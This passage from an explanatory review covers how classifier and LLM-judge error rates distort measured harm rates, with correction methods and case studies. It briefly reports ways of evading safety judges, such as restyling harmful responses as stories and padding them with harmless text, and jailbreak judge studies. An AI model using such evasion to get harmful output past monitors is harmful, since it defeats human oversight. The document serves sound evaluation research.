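Recall has little effect on the measured rate here. If the classifier caught only half of the harmful conversations, the measured rate would be 1.05% instead of 1.09%. *Relative* error, the size of the error as a share of the true rate, shows why:

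(m − t) / t = (r − 1) + f × (1 − t) / t.

Poor recall can lower the measured harm rate by at most 100% of the true rate. The relative error from false positives has no such limit, because it is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true rate, and so it grows as harm becomes rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example with a prevalence of 0.1%, recall of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.1%. The measured rate is about 90% too high, and roughly half of the flags are false.

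Changes over time are hard to see for the same reason. If the developer halved the rate of dangerous advice from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.05%, and someone watching a monthly chart would probably miss the improvement.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know the classifier's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

t = (m − f) / (r − f).

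Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. It subtracts the flag rate we would expect if nothing were harmful, then divides the result by the difference between the share of harmful responses flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged. For the health chatbot it gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. It also gives 50% for both of Chouldechova and colleagues' systems if we use each system's own error rates.

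The correction needs a labelled sample of harmful responses to estimate r and a labelled sample of harmless ones to estimate f. The ratio of harmful to harmless responses in these samples need not match real use, so the developer could seek out extra harmful cases. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and then deciding which kind of response needs more labels.

In practice the developer would know r and f only approximately. Suppose that clinicians label 500 harmless conversations and the classifier wrongly flags five of them. The estimated false positive rate is then 1%, and the correction gives the true harm rate. If the classifier had flagged four, the estimate would be 0.8% and the corrected harm rate about 0.31%, three times the true rate. If it had flagged six, the corrected rate would be negative. A difference of one flag in 500 could easily arise by chance,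 so this sample is far too small to correct a rate this low.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for documented pregnancies, which appear in about one in a thousand reports. At that prevalence, a corrected count is meaningless unless the false positive rate is almost zero. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports found by an initial search, about 78% of which were real cases. The correction is stable there, but it can't recover cases that the initial search missed.

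The estimate is also unstable when r is close to f, even if harm is common, because the correction divides every error in the numerator by r − f. This difference, often called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect classifier. It is 0 for a classifier that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, in which case the measured rate contains no information about harm and the correction would divide by zero. An error of two percentage points in the estimate of f becomes roughly 2.5 points if J is 0.8, and roughly 20 points if J is 0.1.

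Lee and colleagues derive the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With n responses that only the judge has assessed, h labelled harmful responses and g labelled harmless ones, it is

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/g + t² × r(1 − r)/h] / (r − f)².

The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainties in the measured rate, the false positive rate and the recall. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels. Of those two, the false positive term has nearly all the weight when harm is rare.

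A corrected figure may therefore be more useful as a check than as the main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, has a judge that flags too much. Its main findings are the violations that a program can verify and the judge's uncorrected result, and it reports the Rogan–Gladen figure as a sensitivity analysis. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that no such correction can help when a judge flags nothing.

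### Why precision is not enough

A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision. If only 22% of the flags are correct, keeping 22% of the rate seems natural.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusts jailbreak success rates for judge errors. The researchers ran an automatic judge on attacked models' responses and had people label 6,642 of the responses it flagged. The people considered only 1,437 of these (22%) harmful. The researchers then multiplied the attack success rates measured by various judges by each judge's precision, the share of its flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

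False alarms clearly inflated the original rates. But multiplying by precision removes the false alarms without adding back the harm that the judge missed. The product m × precision is the share of all responses that are both harmful and flagged, which equals r × t. To get the true rate, we also have to divide by recall:

t = m × precision / r.

OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 5.6% of 1,040 responses as harmful, with a precision of 22% and a recall of 27%. Multiplying the measured rate by precision gives about 1.25%, the share of responses that were both harmful and flagged (13 of 1,040). Dividing that share by recall gives the true rate, 4.6%. Correcting for precision alone would have changed a slight overestimate of 5.6% into a severe underestimate of 1.25%.

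*A Coin Flip for Safety* can't make the second adjustment because nobody labelled the responses that its automatic judge didn't flag. The team skipped them because nearly all would have been refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The paper's corrected rates are best read as the part of the success rate that comes from flagged responses. They may not rank the attacks correctly, since the judge could have missed more successes from one attack than from another.

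Precision depends on prevalence, so a precision figure from one study also can't be used in another with a different rate of harm. The health chatbot's classifier had a precision of 9%, but its precision would be 91% if 10% of conversations were harmful.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating recall and the false positive rate altogether. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) runs the judge on a large set of responses, has people label a small random sample of the same kind, and uses the sample to measure how far the judge's rate is off:

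estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

For example, suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 responses. In a separate random sample of 200, it flags 62 (31%) and people label 52 (26%) harmful. The judge's rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 25%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if chance alone decides which responses people label. They also prove that in large samples its variance is lower than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, λ:

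estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so the judge's labels get little weight unless the judge is good.

The table applies the variance formulas to an invented case. The true rate is 25%, people have labelled 200 random responses, and the judge has assessed so many others that sampling them adds no uncertainty. Each entry is the approximate margin of error of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

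| Method | Good judge (recall 90%, false positive rate 10%) | Poor judge (recall 60%, false positive rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.0 | ±6.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.2 | ±33.9 |
| PPI | ±4.3 | ±8.3 |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 | ±5.9 |

With the poor judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is nearly useless, ordinary PPI is worse than using human labels alone, and PPI++ is barely better. With the good judge, all three methods help modestly. PPI++ reaches ±3.9 with 200 human labels, while a researcher using human labels alone would need about 470 to match it.

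Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased when the mix of harmful and harmless responses differs between the labelled sample and the large set, as long as the judge's error rates for each kind of response are the same in both. By contrast, PPI assumes that harm is equally common in both, because the amount by which a judge overstates the rate depends on the true rate. Without reweighting, PPI would give the wrong answer if a researcher had deliberately collected harmful examples for the sample.

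For cases where labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the true rate, recall and false positive rate together, while keeping recall and the false positive rate within ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This can introduce some bias but makes the estimate more stable. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that estimated the judge's errors separately for responses it was more and less confident about reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

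### Borrowing error rates from another model

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the error rates from the labelled sample also hold for the responses it corrects. That assumption can fail even within one system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that a judge may make more mistakes on risky, widely seen content than on a convenient validation set, which would make the correction wrong too. The effect of a change in error rates on a comparison can be calculated, and the next section examines how often error rates change between settings.

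It is tempting to measure a judge's errors on one model and reuse them for the next, because this halves the labelling for a comparison of two models. If both models share the same r and f, the corrected difference between them is

(measured rate for A − measured rate for B) / (r − f).

The correction enlarges the measured difference but cannot change its sign. If differential error has put the models in the wrong order, the correction makes the wrong conclusion look stronger.

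Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Judges read two models' reasoning, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measured the judges' errors on Qwen and applied those measurements to both models.

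| Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction was less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected, and its 95% intervals were entirely below zero. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen but only 0.09 on Gemma 3, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points for the same judge. PPI++ got the direction right but not the size. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases instead of looking for the estimator with the best result.

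Checking whether J differs between the models gives some protection. The difference in J was obvious in biology, but on mathematics questions it could have been due to chance, and the shared correction still turned a true difference of +0.3 points into −8.9 with Mistral Large. PPI++ has the same problem if it shares labels between models in the same way, because Fiedler proves that it then becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction.

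Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found the same problem when comparing versions of AI coding agents. Three language models judged whether patches by 35 agents had fixed 250 software issues, and the projects' own tests provided the reference labels. Across 20 pairs of versions, such as a model and its successor, the judges' raw scores misstated the difference in success rate by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the judges' error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points.

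One reason was that the judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents, even on the same issue. A correction based on the older and usually weaker agent therefore subtracted too few false successes. Both studies measured whether answers or code were correct. A safety judge's error rates might be more stable across models, but researchers would have to show this before using one model's error rates to correct another's results.

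### Can an imperfect classifier still rank models?

Many studies want to know which model is better and don't need an accurate rate for each. If a judge has the same recall and false positive rate on two models, the measured difference is

(r − f) × true difference.

If a classifier has the same recall (r) and false positive rate (f) for every model, and r is greater than f, it shrinks the differences between the models' harm rates but keeps their order. Even a poor classifier could therefore rank models correctly given enough responses. If the error rates differ between models, the order can be wrong when the difference in errors outweighs the true difference in harm rates.

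Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, make the best case for using imperfect classifiers. They asked six language models for counterspeech (replies that challenge hate speech) with or without particular attributes, such as a factual correction or an accusation of hypocrisy, and trained a classifier to detect each attribute. Each model wrote 1,000 replies per attribute, and two experts labelled 100 of them. They then ranked the models by how well they had followed the instructions, once using the classifier's labels and once using the experts' labels.

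Kendall's τ measures how closely the rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The F1 scores in the table are averages over each attribute's categories, measured on a separate test set.

| Attribute | Classifier's F1 | Kendall's τ with the experts |
|---|---|---|
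| Denouncing | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Factual | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Hypocrisy | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.81 | Positive, not significant |
| Stance | 0.75 | Positive, not significant |

The hypocrisy classifier was the least accurate of the five, but it ranked the six models almost exactly as the experts did, with only one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order (τ = 0.87). The empathy classifier had a much higher F1 but did not rank the models reliably. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers comparing models should test a classifier's rankings directly, because F1 predicts them poorly.

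Their results support using classifiers to rank models under favourable conditions. For each yes-or-no attribute, half of the replies were meant to have it, so false positives could not dominate the count as they do when harm is rare. The team also ranked models by F1 against the instructions, and a classifier can get that ranking right even if its flagged rate is far from the true rate. There were only six models, and the team accepted a classifier if the 90% interval for τ was above zero, which is a low bar. For the factual attribute, the team also trained a classifier on each annotator's labels. Most of these five classifiers' rankings agreed at least moderately with one another, but only two classifiers passed the same test, so agreement between classifiers would not have been a substitute for the experts.

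Li found that judges with large errors could still recover a broad ranking. The coding agents' true success rates ranged from 20% to 78%, and the judges' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking by tests. Ignoring ties, this means the judges put about 86% to 90% of pairs in the right order. Successive versions differed much less, half the time by under five points. In 8 of 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests did not confirm. After one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges.

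A ranking of two drafts would be useful to the health chatbot's developer even if both measured rates were wrong. Suppose one draft gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations and the other in 0.05%, and the classifier again has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 750,000 conversations with each draft, compared with about 47,000 if the classifier made no mistakes. Even then, the ranking would be reliable only if the classifier had the same error rates on both drafts. If the safer draft's wording raised the classifier's false positive rate on that draft from 1% to 1.05%, the measured difference would disappear.

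## Does a classifier stay accurate in a new setting?

Researchers measure a judge's recall and false positive rate on one set of texts, labelled under one definition of harm, and then run the judge on other texts. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to train or check a classifier and the data it is later used on. Whether the old error rates still apply depends on what has changed.

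### Text, prevalence and meaning

Suppose clinicians checked the health chatbot's classifier last year. Since then, any of these changes could have happened.

- *The text changes.* The developer updates the chatbot, and it now writes in a chattier style. It gives dangerous advice as often as before, and clinicians would still recognise it, but the classifier has seen few examples worded this way.
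- *The prevalence changes.* The developer fixes a fault that caused most of the dangerous advice. The remaining cases read like the old ones, but there are far fewer of them.
- *The meaning of harm changes.* New clinical guidance says that people with a certain symptom should see a doctor within a day instead of a week. Advice to wait three days used to be acceptable and is now dangerous, though its wording is the same.

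The table uses an invented test set of 1,000 responses. At first, half the responses are harmful, and the classifier has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The text change cuts its recall to 50%. The prevalence change cuts the harmful share to 5%. Under the new definition, 100 of the 500 harmless responses count as harmful, and the classifier flags 10 of them.

| | At first | Text changes | Prevalence changes | Meaning changes |
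|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 50% | 50% | 5% | 60% |
| Flagged | 45% | 30% | 13.5% | 45% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 89% | 83% | 30% | 91% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 70% | 89.5% | 77% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

A change in the text can change recall, the false positive rate or both, and every other measure follows from these. A change in prevalence alone leaves both rates unchanged, along with the AUC, which does not depend on how many texts of each kind there are. But it changes precision, F1, kappa and accuracy, and not always in the same direction. In the table, accuracy improves while precision falls so far that most of the flags are wrong.

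When the definition of harm changes, the classifier's flags stay the same, so a monthly chart of the flagged share would show no change even though the true rate of harm has risen from 50% to 60%. Only new labels made under the new definition would show the increase. Precision rises in this example because the new definition is broader, and a narrower one would have lowered it.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works after a change in prevalence, but it can fail after either of the other changes. Real shifts usually combine several changes, and readers can't separate them if a study reports only accuracy or F1.

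### Hate-speech classifiers on one another's data

Researchers who built hate-speech classifiers ran into this problem before language-model judges were common. They usually trained a classifier on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. From 2018, several teams tried *cross-dataset testing*, training on one dataset and testing on another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews the results.

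An early example, *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), tested several published models on one another's datasets and found that none transferred well. On Twitter hate speech, the macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts) of two kinds of neural network fell by more than 30 points out of 100. Another team found drops of about 30 points for two models that researchers had considered the best available. Classifiers based on BERT, a newer language model, lost between 2 and 30 points.

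Part of the drop in accuracy occurred because the original scores were too high. The original tests of two leading models had let information from the test data into training. In one popular dataset, two users had written 65% of the hate speech, and their tweets appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could score well by recognising how those two people wrote.

Yin and Zubiaga describe causes that fit all three kinds of change. Wording differs between datasets, partly because their creators used different keywords to find posts. People also invent spellings and code words to avoid moderation, such as "Skype" or "banana" in place of a slur. In one study, rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the hateful comments that classifiers missed on Wikipedia and 43% of those they missed on Twitter. Prevalence differs because researchers deliberately collect extra offensive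 posts, which generally make up less than 3% of social media content.

Datasets also define hate speech differently. One dataset's guidelines count any tweet that uses a racist or sexist slur. Under another's, an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. A third's cover only hatred of women and immigrants. If a classifier trained on the first dataset flags a tweet in the second because it contains a slur, the test may count an error even though the classifier correctly applied the definition it was trained on.

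Most cross-dataset tests cannot show how much each cause contributes, but they can rule out prevalence if they report AUC, which does not depend on it. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) trained a simple word-based classifier on a dataset called GOTHate and got an AUC of 0.645 on another, HASOC19. After training on HASOC19 and testing on GOTHate, the AUC was 0.512, about chance level. These low scores must therefore come from differences in wording or definitions. A modern language model would probably do better, but the gap between the two results shows that performance in one direction is a poor guide to performance in the other.

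Researchers have not found a reliable way to predict which datasets will transfer. In one study, classifiers trained on any of three datasets scored above 70 on the other two, while results involving datasets outside this group were around 60 or lower. The team attributed the better transfer to less biased sampling and a higher share of explicit abuse. Other researchers attributed good transfer to a higher share of abusive posts overall, but two of the three datasets had relatively few.

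*HateDay* (2024) tested publicly available classifiers in a setting closer to real deployment. It used 240,000 human-labeled tweets, drawn at random from everything posted on September 21, 2022, and covering eight languages and four countries. The classifiers did much worse on these tweets than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages. Because hate speech is rare on Twitter, we would expect low precision on a random sample even if a classifier's recall and false positive rate had not changed.

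### An off-the-shelf classifier

Many researchers use an existing classifier instead of training their own. *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, compares Perspective API with a classifier trained on part of HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. It tests both on posts from a different part of the dataset.

Perspective API and the HateXplain classifier had almost the same precision, at 0.79 and 0.78. But Perspective API found only 13% of the hate speech, while the HateXplain classifier found 78%. A researcher who checked each tool only by reading a sample of flagged posts would have thought them equally good.

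The comparison favoured the HateXplain classifier, as Ofcom acknowledges, and Perspective API might well outperform it on other data. Perspective API also scores toxicity, which is a different concept from hate speech. Part of the gap may come from the cutoff, since a lower one would have caught more posts but lowered precision. The 13% therefore applies to one tool on one dataset at one cutoff, and nobody could have known it without labelling some of that data.

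Ofcom was interested because researchers use such classifiers to test whether bans, warnings and other measures reduce hate speech. In the studies it reviewed, no researchers who used an off-the-shelf classifier had checked it on their own data. If recall is very low, a real reduction can be too small to detect. A measure may also change how people write. Ofcom cites a study in which pro-eating-disorder communities on Instagram adapted their language to get around moderation. If users do this after a ban, a classifier could record a fall in harm that never happened.

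### The same harm in a different style

A change of style can affect a judge even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 model responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, as bullet points, formal news and stories. A person labelled the rewrites without seeing the original judges' labels and agreed with the original human labels at least 99% of the time. The harm had stayed the same, so any change in the judges' errors came from the style.

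The table gives the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose by 24 percentage points when responses were written as stories. Its false positive rate also fell from 22% to 14%, so it was less likely to flag harmful and harmless responses alike. Together, these changes would cut the measured harm rate from 55% to 39%. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than one that gives the same content plainly.

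The 24-point effect amounts to 12 of only 50 harmful responses, so its exact size is uncertain. It also depended on the judge. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harm in stories than in the originals, although it flagged more harmless stories than harmless originals.

Eiras and colleagues also deliberately tried to fool the classifiers, for example by adding harmless text before and after each response. WildGuard had the highest accuracy on the original responses (93%), but it missed every harmful response once this text was added. The HarmBench classifier, which storytelling had affected most, missed no more than before. Results on ordinary responses would not have predicted either outcome.

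Models also differ in writing style even when no one restyles their responses. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, compares judges' labels with human labels on responses from five models. As a judge, GPT-4.1-mini agreed especially poorly with the human labels on responses from DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. For those two models, two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30 percentage points apart.

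### Public prompts and novel prompts

Developers may have trained their classifiers on the public prompts that researchers use to test them, or on similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

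About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the novel ones (135 harmful and 10 harmless). This difference could lower a model's accuracy on the novel set even if it recognised harmful prompts equally well in both. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all the harmful prompts combined, so we can estimate how many it caught in each set.

| | Qwen3Guard-8B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
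|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, public prompts | 91.0% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy, novel prompts | 33.8% | 24.8% |
| Recall, public prompts | 90–91% | 21–22% |
| Recall, novel prompts | 29–36% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard did miss far more of the novel prompts. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed. It already missed most harmful prompts and rarely flagged harmless ones, so its accuracy fell when nearly all the prompts were harmful. Young sensibly recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, but the gap in accuracy is a poor measure of that when the proportion of harmful prompts also changes.

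Qwen3Guard may have done worse on the novel prompts just because they are harder. Young designed them to get past guard models, and there are so few of them that the margin of error is about 8 points. The drop does not prove that Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on the public prompts, and Young does not claim that it does.

The standard for "harmful" may have changed as well. In one of the novel prompts, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. This could be attempted fraud or an ordinary question, and a guard model receives only the text. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for these prompts (kappa was 0.89), but a company might not be wrong to allow such questions.

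### New domains and formats

Relabelling old datasets under one definition can prevent differences in what the labels mean from affecting a comparison. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* with 32,460 conversations and other interactions from nine datasets, covering 15 kinds of harm from hate speech to violations by AI agents. Three language models labelled everything, and people settled the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The team trained guard models on seven of the datasets, setting aside some examples for testing, and kept the other two out of training entirely.

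On familiar sources, the trained version of Qwen3Guard-8B had an accuracy of 89.0% and an F1 of 91.3 for unsafe conversations. On the held-out sources, its accuracy was 81.5%, which looks like a mild decline, but its F1 was 36.9. Accuracy gives the share of errors, and because

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors),

we can then work out the share of correct flags. It fell from about 57% of all conversations to about 5%.

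Much of this fall is due to prevalence. The reported scores imply that at least 57% of the familiar test set was unsafe, compared with between 15% and 24% of the held-out set. But recall also fell, from at least 83% to at most about 35%. Accuracy on the held-out set still looks respectable because most of that set was safe, so a model that flagged nothing would have scored between 76% and 85%.

Trained versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma had F1 scores of 90.5 and 90.9 on familiar sources, almost the same as Qwen3Guard. On held-out sources, they scored 66.1 and 65.6. Someone choosing among the three by their scores on familiar sources could not have predicted the gap of nearly 30 points among them on held-out sources. A system by Mo and colleagues that sends each conversation to specialist classifiers scored slightly higher, at 66.3.

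A new setting can change the format of the text as well as its source. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model on eight sets of ordinary prompts and responses, where its F1 ranged from 66 to 86. Its F1 was 9.8 on records of AI agents using tools and 4.3 on records that it had to check against a specific policy. The last score reflects both a new format and a new definition of a violation, so it does not measure the effect of format alone.

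The model's confidence became unreliable too. *Expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was below 10 points on all the ordinary tests and between 39 and 50 on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many errors in a new format.

Pham and colleagues reduced both problems by training the model on 1,000 cases, each presented as a prompt, a response, a conversation and a record of one or more agents. F1 rose to 66.4 on the agent records and 64.8 on the policy checks, and changed little on the ordinary tests. The training data were mostly synthetic, and the team does not claim that the improvement extends to entirely new kinds of harm.

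*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found a similar problem with Llama Guard 3 outside ordinary content moderation. The classifier flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the hidden instructions in AgentDojo. Its false positive rate was almost the same, at 9% and 10% respectively. If half the cases in a set like AgentDojo were attacks, a Rogan–Gladen correction using the error rates from the curated set would estimate the share of attacks at about 30%.

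### A new definition of harm

A researcher can give a language-model judge a new definition of harm by putting it in the prompt. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow such a definition. They wrote two variants of a standard safety policy. The first counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. The second counted any mention of a sensitive category as unsafe, including a neutral request for self-harm resources.

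The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the variants on prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but they changed only about 5% on average, and accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. When the team removed the policy, average accuracy changed by at most about two points. The judges seem to have relied mainly on the idea of safety they learned in training, which happened to match the standard policy.

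Most judges could follow an unusual policy when it did not conflict with that idea. When the policy counted only mentions of a ball sport as unsafe, most of them labelled every case correctly. The exceptions were the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, which mislabelled between 15% and 45% of the texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but safe under the sports policy.

The wording of the task also mattered. Judges changed their verdicts in response to the variants more than twice as often when the team asked them to sort prompts into "1" and "2" under the same rules, without mentioning safety. This rewording is an easy workaround, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts more readily may also be easier to mislead.

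The judges handled new words better than new rules. The team wrote 194 English prompts that relied on slang or events from after July 2024, which was near the end of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06, and some weaker models caught up with stronger ones. For the health chatbot, a note explaining a new drug name might help the judge, while one about new clinical guidance could have little effect. The developer would have to check whether the notes changed the verdicts.

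### How can the same classifier be 90% accurate and near chance?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges do little better than guessing on the outputs of attacked models. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People labelled only the outputs that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had scored above 0.5 out of 1. They graded the model's compliance from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful, even if the content would not work.

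Of the 6,642 labelled outputs, 22% were harmful according to the paper's counts, although its printed percentages for harmful and harmless are swapped. The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on a subset of 2,746 outputs. The subset had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time.

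The paper gives average accuracy as both 53% and 57%. For undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate on outputs from Gemma-27B. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so it barely distinguished harmful outputs from harmless ones at any cutoff.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 596 responses from its own validation set, using the majority view of three people as the reference label. The classifier matched that label on 90.1% of the responses, with 97.4% recall and 83.5% precision. Three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges matched it on between 57% and 77%. Gao did not tune their prompts, so better wording might have helped.

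Both results for the HarmBench classifier can be correct because the harmless outputs in the first study were ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly rated as harmful. Few of them were plain refusals, which nearly any judge classifies correctly. In this invented example, a judge assesses 10,000 outputs.

| Output | Number | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless, obviously so | 8,000 | 7,920 |
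| Harmless, but looks harmful | 1,000 | 200 |

The judge classifies 9,020 of the 10,000 outputs correctly, or 90%. If researchers keep only the harmful outputs and the harmless ones that look harmful, its accuracy falls to 55% (1,100 of 2,000), even though its behaviour is the same in both cases.

Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If its recall was still 97% on the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, its 58% accuracy there would mean that it wrongly flagged about 81% of the harmless ones. That rate is believable because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged those harmless outputs too.

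Selection probably explains only part of the difference in accuracy. The models and attacks also differed, and the same team built the HarmBench classifier and its validation set, so the labels probably suit the classifier better than another team's would. The two studies cannot show how much each difference contributed. The near-chance accuracy was measured on hard cases, so it does not estimate how often these judges are right across all of an attacked model's outputs. Estimating that would require labels for a random sample that included outputs StrongREJECT had passed.

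Wan and colleagues found that judges agree about most failed attacks, and the measured success rate depends on the harder cases that remain. An attack that tries thousands of times and keeps whatever a judge flags can also produce many more of the hard cases that mislead judges.

The HarmBench classifier's results on several test sets show how little we can learn from a single accuracy figure. The first row comes from Wan and colleagues' 1,040 responses.

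| Test set | Harmful | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses to one attack on two Llama models | 5% | 97% | 56% | 0.6% |
| Its own validation set (Gao) | 45% | 90% | 97% | 16% |
| JailbreakBench responses (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 83% | 88% | 22% |
| The same responses as stories (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Flagged outputs, direct requests, two models (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | 50% | 45% and 58% | – | – |

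The classifier had its highest accuracy on the set where it missed nearly half of the harmful responses. Harmful responses were rare in that set, so missing them barely lowered its accuracy. A developer choosing a classifier would learn more from its recall and false positive rate on a sample of their own data than from any of the accuracy figures.

### When judges agree and are wrong

Researchers without human labels might hope to trust a verdict when several judges share it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with a concordance score. If p is the share of judges that call an output harmful, the score is

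1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split scores only about 0.19.

The researchers averaged this score over the outputs for each of the 100 requests and compared the average with the judges' accuracy. The judges were not reliably more accurate on requests where they agreed more, and on several requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The judges' average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either.

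A panel of judges can't correct mistakes that all its judges make. On outputs that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. If their mistakes had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. The choice of outputs probably made this worse, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly rated every harmless output in the set as harmful. A panel may do better on ordinary outputs, but evaluators would still need to check its agreement against human labels.

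The researchers also built a smaller benchmark from the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Success rates measured on this benchmark are more trustworthy, but it leaves out the kinds of harm that judges find hardest to recognise.

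## What happens when outputs are selected by their classifier score?

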